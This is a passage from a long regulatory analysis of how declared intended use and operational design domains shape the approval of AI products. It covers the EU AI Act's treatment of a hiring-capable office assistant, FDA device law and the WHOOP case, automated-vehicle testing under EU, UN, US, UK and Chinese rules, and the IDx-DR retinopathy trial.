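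The rule on broad descriptions is more open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider intends and has specified, whereas the draft allows an intention to be inferred from what the materials leave out. The draft also treats some uses as part of the intended purpose because they are foreseeable, although Article 3(13) applies foreseeability to misuse, which lies outside that purpose. A defender of the rule could reply that a company advertising a tool for every task in every department has specified hiring, because hiring is a task of the personnel department. This reply is persuasive for such an advertisement, but less so for a vague description of a writing aid that can read CVs.

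The guidelines will not be binding even when final, so only the Court of Justice can settle the point. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. A provider should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before relying on the wording of paragraph 12.

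### One office assistant, described three ways

Suppose a company sells an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads and writes documents. If a user uploads forty CVs and asks for the best five, the assistant can rank them. Annex III lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the company's description of the assistant's purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk. The table uses invented descriptions, and the results follow the draft guidelines.

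| Wording | Status |
|---|---|
| All materials: "Helps with any task in any department." No limits anywhere. | High-risk |
| Terms of service: "Not for use in recruitment." Sales page: a video in which a manager asks for the five best CVs. | High-risk |
| Instructions, terms, sales pages and technical documentation: "Drafts, summarises and translates documents. Not for filtering, scoring or ranking job applicants." No hiring examples. | Not high-risk on account of hiring |

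With the first wording, ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee, and nothing in the materials rules it out. With the second, the exclusion fails because of the video. The company cannot rely on Article 6(3) in either case, because ranking applicants is profiling. A sentence telling managers to make the final decision themselves would not change that.

Under the third wording, a customer who ranks applicants is misusing the product and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The company has to keep its materials consistent with that wording. A customer story on its blog about faster hiring would be promotional material and would suggest that hiring is an intended use. The draft does not require the assistant to refuse to rank applicants, but a refusal would make the exclusion more credible and would also reach users who never read the terms.

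The company could also sell a separate tool that only converts CVs into a standard format. Its declared purpose includes recruitment, but the task is preparatory, so the tool may qualify for the exemption, which would leave only the duties to document and register. If the tool's output feeds a ranking in the assistant, both become parts of one high-risk system.

For one group of uses, EU rules no longer depend only on the declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the omnibus has prohibited companies from placing on the market systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if the system is intended for this purpose. It also applies if the system's design or capabilities make such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. A disclaimer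 cannot replace those safeguards. If this test were extended to Annex III, it would cover almost every capable chatbot without comparable safeguards, since most can rank CVs.

### Intended use in US device law

Under US law, the first question is whether software is a medical device. The statute defines a device as something intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Since 2016 it has excluded software that is intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to disease. An app that plays relaxing music to help people manage stress is therefore not a device, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). But a claim that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder would take it outside the wellness category.

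If the software is a device, its intended use also affects its class, which runs from I for the lowest risk to III for the highest. The FDA's regulations group devices into types, largely by purpose, and each type has a class. Non-invasive blood pressure monitors, for example, are class II. A device with a new intended use fits no existing type, so it starts in class III and needs full premarket approval unless the FDA reclassifies it through the De Novo route. It also cannot get 510(k) clearance, which requires an older device with the same intended use.

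A maker cannot settle a product's intended use just by stating it. Section 801.4 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines the term as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Their statements can show this intent, but so can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA can therefore find an intended use that the maker has never advertised. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) notes that promotional claims were no longer central after that year's revision.

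If a maker knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, that knowledge can also count as evidence of intent. Under a narrow safe harbour, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely from a firm's knowledge that health care providers use its authorised or exempted device for that purpose. This protects the maker of an authorised scan program that doctors use off label, but not a company whose unauthorised wristband is popular with people who have hypertension.

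### WHOOP and the wellness label

WHOOP, a maker of screenless fitness bands, tested these rules in 2025 with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, it estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP had no FDA authorisation for the feature and argued that it needed none because the feature's purpose was to help people understand how their bodies respond to daily life.

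The FDA rejected that argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July. It said that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that provided an estimate was intended for diagnosis. It cited WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep, and a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to mark a target range. The FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels never mentioned hypertension, and it considered WHOOP's feature to have the same intended use as those.

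The FDA judged that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design, and it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor hypertension. It added that the feature would not be low-risk even if it were a wellness product. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go untreated.

The gauge and the sentence about sleep are ordinary evidence of intent under section 801.4. The argument from inherent association goes further by making the measurement itself decisive, whatever wording the maker uses. It is also hard to limit, because doctors use pulse and blood oxygen in diagnosis too, yet the FDA's current wellness guidance accepts a monitor of both for hikers.

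Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued the revised *General Wellness* guidance, which accepts blood pressure estimates from non-invasive sensors if the maker intends them solely for wellness. The product must not replace an authorised device or guide medical treatment, and the maker must validate any values that resemble clinical ones. Labels, advertising and screens must not refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or describe the product as medical grade. One example in the guidance is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess activity and recovery, much like WHOOP's product.

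FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the "only stipulation" concerned companies claiming that something was medical grade, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). In 2025, WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and gave the blood pressure feature as an example.

The case ended on 17 June 2026. Krueger (2026), who had signed the warning, wrote in *Closeout Letter* that the FDA did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users would not mistake it for a clinical classification. The letter covers only the modified version. Krueger also did not concede that the feature is not a device, so a later administration could return to the reasoning of July 2025.

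No court ruled on the dispute, and WHOOP's success depended on a change of policy as well as changes to the product. The hazard the FDA described in 2025 remains, because people with hypertension can still check their blood pressure reading each morning. Validation reduces the risk of a false reading but does not prevent that use. The guidance still advises makers to consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. The FDA does regulate blood pressure monitors, and it cited this against WHOOP in its warning letter. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns of new ambiguities. A maker that wants to sell to patients with hypertension still needs authorisation. Aktiia obtained 510(k) clearance for Hilo, a rival cuffless monitor, in July 2025, according to Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?*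 (2025).

### Design intent in driving

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply to road vehicles. Vehicle law has its own distinction between systems that assist a driver and systems that replace one, which regulators usually define using the levels in SAE International's standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must respond to whatever the system misses. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD) while engaged.

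The 2021 edition of J3016 assigns levels of driving automation according to the manufacturer's design intent, and no test can conclusively establish a level. Two cars could drive the same route in the same way but belong to different levels because one manufacturer expects the driver to catch errors and the other does not. This difference has legal consequences in California, which requires permits for testing and deploying vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 but not for Level 2 cars. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars also do not have to declare an ODD to the state.

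Tesla relied on this distinction when it released its Full Self-Driving software to customers. It told the California DMV in late 2020 that the feature for city streets was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), the law professor William Widen and the automated-vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman objected that Tesla was in effect testing a prototype automated vehicle on public roads with its customers as test drivers. J3016 supports part of their case, since it classifies a prototype designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it. The presence of an attentive human therefore does not prove that a system is Level 2, and a regulator has to look at what the maker is trying to build.

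Their argument depends on which statements count as evidence of intent. The product's name and the company's public promises suggested automation, but its letters to the regulator and its instructions to drivers described assistance. Section 801.4 would let the FDA weigh all of these together. J3016 has no comparable rule of evidence because it was written as a vocabulary for engineers.

Defenders of design intent are right that good performance on the road cannot show that a driver is unnecessary, because a car may drive without error for thousands of miles and still depend on its driver for a rare event. If authorities classified cars by observed skill, a maker that improved its assistance system could find it reclassified as automated, and drivers might conclude that they could stop watching. This justifies asking the maker what role the driver has, but not accepting the answer without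 checking it against the design and the advertising. Widen and Koopman later proposed, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), that liability law use four modes of operation instead of the SAE levels: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, reduces what a manufacturer gains from the Level 2 label in countries that apply the regulation. It requires type approval for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The manufacturer must declare the system boundaries, the verifiable or measurable limits within which the system is designed to assist, such as types of road, speeds or weather. The system must aim to detect when it reaches those boundaries and inform the driver. The manufacturer also may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about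 its capabilities or level of automation.

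## Testing a driving system across its declared domain

Unlike a driver assistance system, a driverless vehicle has no driver to catch what it misses, so an authority needs evidence that it can handle its whole operational design domain (ODD), including combinations of road, weather and traffic that nobody has tried. The European Commission set out the procedure for fully automated vehicles in the EU in Regulation 2022/1426. The procedure combines documents, physical tests and simulation, because none of them could cover a whole ODD alone.

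### From application to certificate

The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD). The regulation lists conditions that the automated driving system (ADS) must recognise, including rain, snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road, but sets no limits for them. The information document that opens the application has a single heading for the ODD, with no template beneath it. A longer documentation package must give the maximum speed, the types of road, the countries or areas, and the required road and weather conditions. The manufacturer keeps the most detailed analysis, which inspectors can read on its premises.

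The package also explains the safety concept, the measures that keep the vehicle free of "unreasonable risk" within its ODD, both when everything works and when something fails. California's rules don't define that phrase, but the EU regulation defines it as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets this standard overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A fleet that beat human drivers on average but did worse at roadworks would therefore fail. However, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria. Accident statistics also rarely record how many hours people spend driving past roadworks or through fog, so the human accident rate for a single scenario is often a guess.

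The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it (a "technical service"), then spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical, whether the vehicle's functions follow it, and whether the manufacturer's test plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios. The required certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system lasts at most three years, and a manufacturer that loses it can also lose the vehicle approval.

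The manufacturer declares the system's boundaries, such as its highest speed, and the authority chooses which combinations of speed, curve, and obstacle type and position to test. The authority arranges track tests of selected functions and checks the vehicle's behaviour in real traffic. Testers also feed false signals into components to see how the vehicle reacts to a fault.

It is less clear how much of this testing the authority must do itself. Under the regulation, it "shall conduct or shall witness at least" the tests on a minimum list. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reads this loosely. Under the guidance, the manufacturer carries out most of the tests, while the authority agrees the parameters and selects which tests to run or attend. The authority must do some physical testing,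 but it decides how much. Read literally, the regulation's sentence covers every relevant test on the list, and by the guidance's own terms the regulation prevails if the two conflict. A manufacturer that plans around the looser reading should get the authority's agreement in writing.

The certificate repeats the operational design domain (ODD), the system boundaries and the maximum speed as the manufacturer declared them. An addendum names the member states and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules. A city considering the vehicle should ask for both documents.

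### How the ODD selects the tests

The minimum list ranges from lane keeping to toll stations. Any listed scenario outside the vehicle's ODD "shall not be taken into consideration". The table applies this rule to the campus shuttle described earlier and to an invented lorry that drives itself between two depots beside a motorway. The shuttle's ODD excludes roadworks, its top speed is 25 km/h, and it is assumed to be unable to change lanes.

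| Listed test | Campus shuttle | Motorway lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane for at least five minutes, with a car and a motorcycle nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Changing lanes, including into an occupied lane | No | Yes |
| Junctions and roundabouts | Those on its roads | Only those near the depots |
| Roadworks marked by signs and cones | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h | Yes | Yes, with motorway criteria |
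| Entering and leaving a motorway | No | Yes |

By excluding roadworks, the shuttle's developer avoids a test of driving through them. The shuttle must still recognise roadworks as the edge of its ODD and stop safely, and the authority must check scenarios at that edge. If the cameras cannot detect cones well enough for the shuttle to drive past them, they may not detect them well enough for it to stop. A declaration like Waymo's in California, which includes freeways and makes no exception for roadworks, would require the test of driving through them, although a single pass on a tidy test site might not have revealed the problem on US Route 101.

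For some scenarios the regulation sets a threshold that applies at every speed. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) at that moment satisfies

$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the deceleration the vehicle can achieve, $\rho$ the delay before it starts to brake and $\tau$ the time its brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles the regulation assumes $\beta$ = 6 m/s², $\rho$ = 0.1 s and $\tau$ = 0.3 s. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, the vehicle must then avoid any collision that is at least 1.64 s away. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s², since harder braking could throw them over, and the threshold rises to 3.63 s. The rule therefore doesn't require the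 shuttle to avoid hitting a car that cuts in when the collision is three seconds away.

A formula lets an authority choose any test speed and know what counts as a pass. It also exposes ambitious declarations, because the thresholds apply in all weather. Tyres cannot decelerate a vehicle at 6 m/s² on snow, so a manufacturer that includes snow in its declared domain may be unable to meet the thresholds by braking.

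### Valet parking and the smallest object

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added separate tests for automated valet parking. Approval had previously been limited to "predefined parking facilities". The new definition covers parking within an operational design domain (ODD), so where the feature may work now depends on the declared ODD. The amendment also lifted the small-series limit for these cars, which is 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year.

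The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list according to its operational design domain (ODD), and the authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand further scenarios. The vehicle may travel at up to 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must specify a maximum speed that suits the car park. The manufacturer also specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. Testers place this object at up to eight positions in the car's path, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

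The manufacturer thus helps decide how hard its own test is. If it specifies a standing child a metre tall, the basic tests need not include a toddler crouching to pick up a toy. The feature must still avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path, so the requirement covers the toddler, but perhaps none of the tests do. An authority can use its power to add scenarios that test such cases, and it should ask why the manufacturer chose that size.

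### Untested combinations

If the ODD includes conditions that nobody tested, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the vehicle "is safely controlled" in them. The strength of the manufacturer's argument depends partly on how the authority chose its tests.

Suppose it drew $n$ combinations at random from a large ODD and the vehicle passed every time. With 95% confidence, the share $f$ of combinations that the vehicle would fail is below the value that solves

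$$(1-f)^n = 0.05.$$

Twenty passes show only that the vehicle would fail fewer than about 14% of combinations. Showing that it would fail fewer than 1% takes 299 passes. Both figures assume that a vehicle that passes a combination once would always pass it.

Authorities usually test difficult cases, on the assumption that a vehicle that handles those will also handle easier ones. This is sound for braking, because higher speed and less grip always make stopping harder. It is less reliable for perception, because low sun on a clear, dry day can blind a camera that works well under heavy cloud.

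A small number of tests also reveals more if the manufacturer does not know the parameters in advance and so cannot tune the vehicle to them. The Joint Research Centre suggests that the authority agree the parameters with the manufacturer, which could allow such tuning. The two could instead agree the ranges and let the authority pick the values on the day of the test.

### Hours without a death

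A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer may use other metrics if it can justify them. The target is useful for estimating how much driving would be needed to confirm that a system meets it.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which a record without deaths would have only a 5% chance:

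$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

For $\lambda = 10^{-7}$, $T$ is about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the small-series scheme's annual limit for one type, would need about four and a half years at 12 hours a day. A single death would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. Even a system ten times safer than the target would have a 26% chance of at least one death in the first 30 million hours.

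The bound applies to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. It is much weaker for any one condition, as the table shows using invented shares for each condition.

| Condition | Share of hours | Hours driven | 95% bound on deaths per hour, if none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 100% | 30,000,000 | $10^{-7}$ |
| Night | 25% | 7,500,000 | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Heavy rain at night | 1% | 300,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
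| Heavy rain at night, at roadworks | 0.01% | 3,000 | $10^{-3}$ |

For heavy rain at night, the bound is a hundred times weaker than for driving as a whole, so this record is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe in those conditions, even if it is. If the true rate in those hours were $10^{-5}$, they alone would add $10^{-7}$ to the average and use up the entire allowance. Showing a rate of $10^{-7}$ for those conditions would take 3 billion hours of ordinary operation, so a manufacturer cannot meet the scenario-specific half of the EU standard by counting deaths.

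Testing before approval falls far short of these totals. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles per phase amounts to 2,000 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. Completing those hours without a death would show only that the rate of deaths is below $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour, which is 15,000 times the EU's indicative figure. Test miles on this scale are useful for finding faults, and a regulator should ask what the manufacturer found and fixed in testing. All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. After an update that changes how the vehicle drives, the earlier hours count only if the manufacturer can show that they still apply.

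Counting events that are more frequent than crashes takes fewer hours of driving. In October 2026 the Commission presented UN negotiators with a study of warning signs such as short following distances. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the researchers used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time, compared with 83% for time to collision.

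Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 10,000 near-crashes for every death. A death rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour then corresponds to $10^{-3}$ near-crashes per hour, and 3,000 hours without one would be enough. But this inference requires the ratio to hold for the automated vehicle, and the dataset comes from human drivers. An automated vehicle might keep a safe distance from every car and still fail to detect a person lying in the road. If it had one death for every 1,000 near-crashes, its true death rate could be ten times the inferred one.

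### What simulation adds and assumes

In a simulator, a manufacturer can produce rain on demand and run a night-time encounter with a pedestrian a million times, varying the walking speed, the clothing and the puddles. If no run ends in a collision, the simulated collision rate is below three in a million encounters. The manufacturer can then weight each condition's result by how often it occurs on real roads, as in the sum $\sum_i p_i r_i$ from the first section.

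That bound holds only in simulation. If the simulated camera detects a pedestrian in heavy rain at 60 m and the real one does so at 40 m, the million runs tested a car with better detection than the real one, and more runs would not correct the error. Regulation 2022/1426 therefore requires the manufacturer to compare simulated results with physical tests, identify the inputs that affect them most, estimate the uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. The simulator also needs a declared envelope, because the assessment has to "define the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used".

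The simulator's envelope has the same weakness as the vehicle's. The manufacturer validates the simulator in a sample of scenarios, which is supposed to show that it performs equally well in the others. Simulation is most useful for rare conditions, but these also have the fewest real measurements to check it against. An assessor should therefore first ask for a comparison of simulated and real results in the worst declared weather.

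Outside checks on the simulator are limited. Ciuffo and colleagues want the authority to approve the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them in the approval process. The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests, but the regulation doesn't allow it to substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's expertise for the manufacturer's. Simulation also cannot replace the physical tests on the minimum list. An amendment to the draft UN rules, proposed in June 2026, would similarly have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

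Simulation and track tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. The regulation calls on manufacturers to derive scenarios from both recorded traffic and expert analysis, and recommends going beyond values already seen in the data. This makes omissions less likely, but a simulation still will not include a fallen power line unless somebody has modelled one.

### Adding places to an approved ODD

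In the EU, a manufacturer can decide how to describe the geography of its ODD, provided that it justifies the choice to the authority. Ciuffo and colleagues expect evidence that the system meets the requirements in the actual places included, however the manufacturer describes them. If the ODD covers several member states, the manufacturer needs evidence that the system follows each state's traffic rules, but the authority does not have to run tests in all of them.

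Adding a place requires amending the approval, possibly with complementary tests. Once the approval includes a place, regulators should not need to test again whether the system can drive there. A city's transport authority may still ask the operator to show that the whole service is safe, for example by explaining how the vehicle will handle local conditions, but it should not repeat the vehicle approval.

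Under the draft guidance for the new UN rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a new area may require no change to the operational design domain (ODD) if it falls within the existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered its conditions. The manufacturer has to amend its safety case if the area's traffic laws or behaviour differ from those under which the system has been shown to comply.

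Suppose the campus shuttle has approval for a site in Lyon. Under the EU guidance, a second site in Lyon and a site in Brussels would both require an amendment if the ODD did not already include them. Under the UN draft, the second Lyon site might need none, while Brussels would need an amended safety case because Belgian traffic law differs. The UN approach saves paperwork when sites are alike, but it relies on the manufacturer to notice differences, such as a tram line at the second site. The draft could require the manufacturer to compare the two sites attribute by attribute before skipping the amendment, which would add little work.

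### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. WP.29 adopted two texts because two treaties govern the subject, and the texts differ in legal status.

Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. Before the vote, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text into its national rules. A party that concludes it cannot explains why in writing.

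Regulation 185 is still a draft under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's approvals. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. Preparations already include a workshop on applying both texts, which first met on 15 October.

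The rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test methods and monitoring after deployment. They contain fewer fixed tests than a reader of the EU regulation might expect. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules have no single performance metric.

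No feasible set of tests could include enough driving to establish the death rate across an operational design domain, so an authority has to examine the manufacturer's reasoning and then monitor what happens on the road. But two competent authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, which is less likely with a braking threshold. These differences matter more under mutual recognition, because other countries accept a lenient authority's approval. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities receiving an approval, the UK delegate answered that they applied only to those granting one.

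The drafting of Regulation 185 is also unfinished in places. A British paper of September 2026 lists requirements that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions without a matching requirement. Until the parties resolve these mismatches, authorities may check some of a manufacturer's duties differently or not check them at all.

The UN definition attaches the ODD to a "feature" of the driving system. A car that can drive itself on motorways and also park itself therefore has two ODDs, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other. The draft guidance on safety cases also covers dependencies within an ODD. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance refer to attributes "and their respective values", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This wording allows for conditional limits, such as the shuttle's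 lower speed in rain.

The car industry's international association, OICA, welcomed both texts at WP.29 and asked for further harmonisation. The disputes now concern technology and responsibility. Britain and its approval authority have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier would not need a new assessment for every model. They also note that the requirements are hard to split, suppliers may withhold information and legal responsibility is unclear. The operational design domain (ODD) poses a practical difficulty, because the same camera has a poorer view over a parked van from a low car than from the roof of a bus.

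Japan has raised the issue of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. These systems may need less detailed maps, which would make expanding into new areas cheaper. But they are harder to assess by the methods described above, because an inspector cannot follow a safety argument through separate functions when the system has none. Japan also notes that results can be difficult to reproduce. If nobody can repeat a failed test, the authority cannot be sure that the manufacturer has fixed the cause.

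### Approval in the United States, Britain and China

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. These standards include no test of how an automated system drives and do not require an ODD. A company can put its software in a conventional car without federal approval.

NHTSA can set conditions on a vehicle that departs from the standards, for instance because it has no mirrors or steering wheel, since the manufacturer then needs an exemption. In 2020 it granted the company Nuro a two-year exemption for a low-speed delivery robot, limited production to 5,000 vehicles and required reports on their operation. The exemption concerned parts such as mirrors and the windscreen, but NHTSA also obtained information about the driving system through it. The same software in an ordinary car would not have triggered those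 conditions. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on safety cases, work zones and testing methods, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

California partly fills the gap by issuing permits for a declared ODD, but the manufacturer drives the required test miles itself, and California has no equivalent of the EU's list of tests that an authority must run or witness. The state does, however, get a record of driving in the places where the service will operate, which tests on a European track cannot provide.

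Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, without a person monitoring it, in the locations and circumstances for which it is intended. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The EU compares automated vehicles with manually driven vehicles in general, whose accident figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the British standard is stricter. It is also harder to measure, because no accident database separates out careful and competent drivers.

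China has combined narrow approvals with a detailed national standard. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The Changan car was limited to congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing. The car from BAIC's Arcfox brand was limited to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. With so few roads, testers can drive all of them, so the tested conditions can come close to the declared ones.

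China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that prepares one safety case for every market will therefore still have to check it against China's additional requirements.

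## Testing a medical AI against its indications for use

The evidence for a medical device depends on who took part in its studies, because testers cannot create a patient with early eye disease and a cataract the way a driving authority can put a dummy on a test track and choose the speed. The maker normally runs the studies. The FDA then judges whether the patients, users and equipment in them match those in the indications for use.

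### What each route demands

How much evidence the maker needs depends on the route by which the device comes to market.

| Route | What the maker has to show | Typical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to an older device in intended use, technology and performance | A comparison with the older device, sometimes on stored images |
| De Novo | That the benefits of a new type of device outweigh its risks | A study of the device itself in the declared patients and setting |
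| Premarket approval | That a high-risk device is safe and effective | Clinical evidence on the device itself |

Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an AI device in a 510(k) review can be equivalent to an older device without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Two devices can therefore have the same indications even if their makers tested them on different patients. In the draft, FDA also asks makers for evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age.

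A De Novo decision also affects later applicants, because the FDA attaches "special controls" that every later device of the same type must meet. For software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina, these controls require clinical data gathered under the expected conditions of use. The maker must report sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears), with confidence intervals. It must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras. Later applicants can then use the 510(k) route, but they still need clinical data.

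IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list as of its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier version of the list and found that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) had come through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA has therefore checked the indications for most medical AI mainly by comparison with an older product.

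### IDx-DR and its trial

IDx-DR is an AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. The FDA authorised it on 11 April 2018 through the De Novo route, because there was no older product to compare it with. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images.

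Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality and reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision. The indications cover use by health care providers, only with the Topcon NW400 camera, in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

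*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics in the United States from January to July 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then ran the test. Certified photographers took a second set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan measuring its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results, and experienced readers there assessed the scans. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

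Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both a software result and an expert grading. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of those cases. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The software could use the images from 96.1% of the people with a complete expert grading.

The table compares the limits in Digital Diagnostics' current *Indications for Use* with the trial. The company, formerly IDx, now sells the product as LumineticsCore.

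| Current limit | Counterpart in the trial |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or over | Participants aged 22 to 84 |
| Diagnosed with diabetes | Diagnosis by standard blood-test criteria |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | The same condition for enrolment |
| Topcon NW400 camera | The only camera that supplied images to the software |
| No vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | The same exclusion |
| No earlier retinal laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery | The same exclusion |
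| Not pregnant | No such exclusion in the paper |
| Used by health care providers | Clinic staff with four hours' training |
| Not for detecting other diseases | The trial was too small to measure accuracy for them |

Most of the limits copy the conditions for joining the trial. The exception is the exclusion of pregnant patients, which is based on medical knowledge rather than a trial result. Retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy, which is a good reason for caution.

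The indications define the user less strictly than the trial did. They allow use by a health care provider who has not had the training, although nobody tested the software with untrained providers. The FDA addressed this through the special controls, which require the maker to provide a training programme.

The camera limit is strict because the evidence is narrow. In a separate repeatability study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each with two cameras, and the results were almost identical. Both cameras were NW400s, however, so the study provides little information about other models.

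### What the trial did not establish

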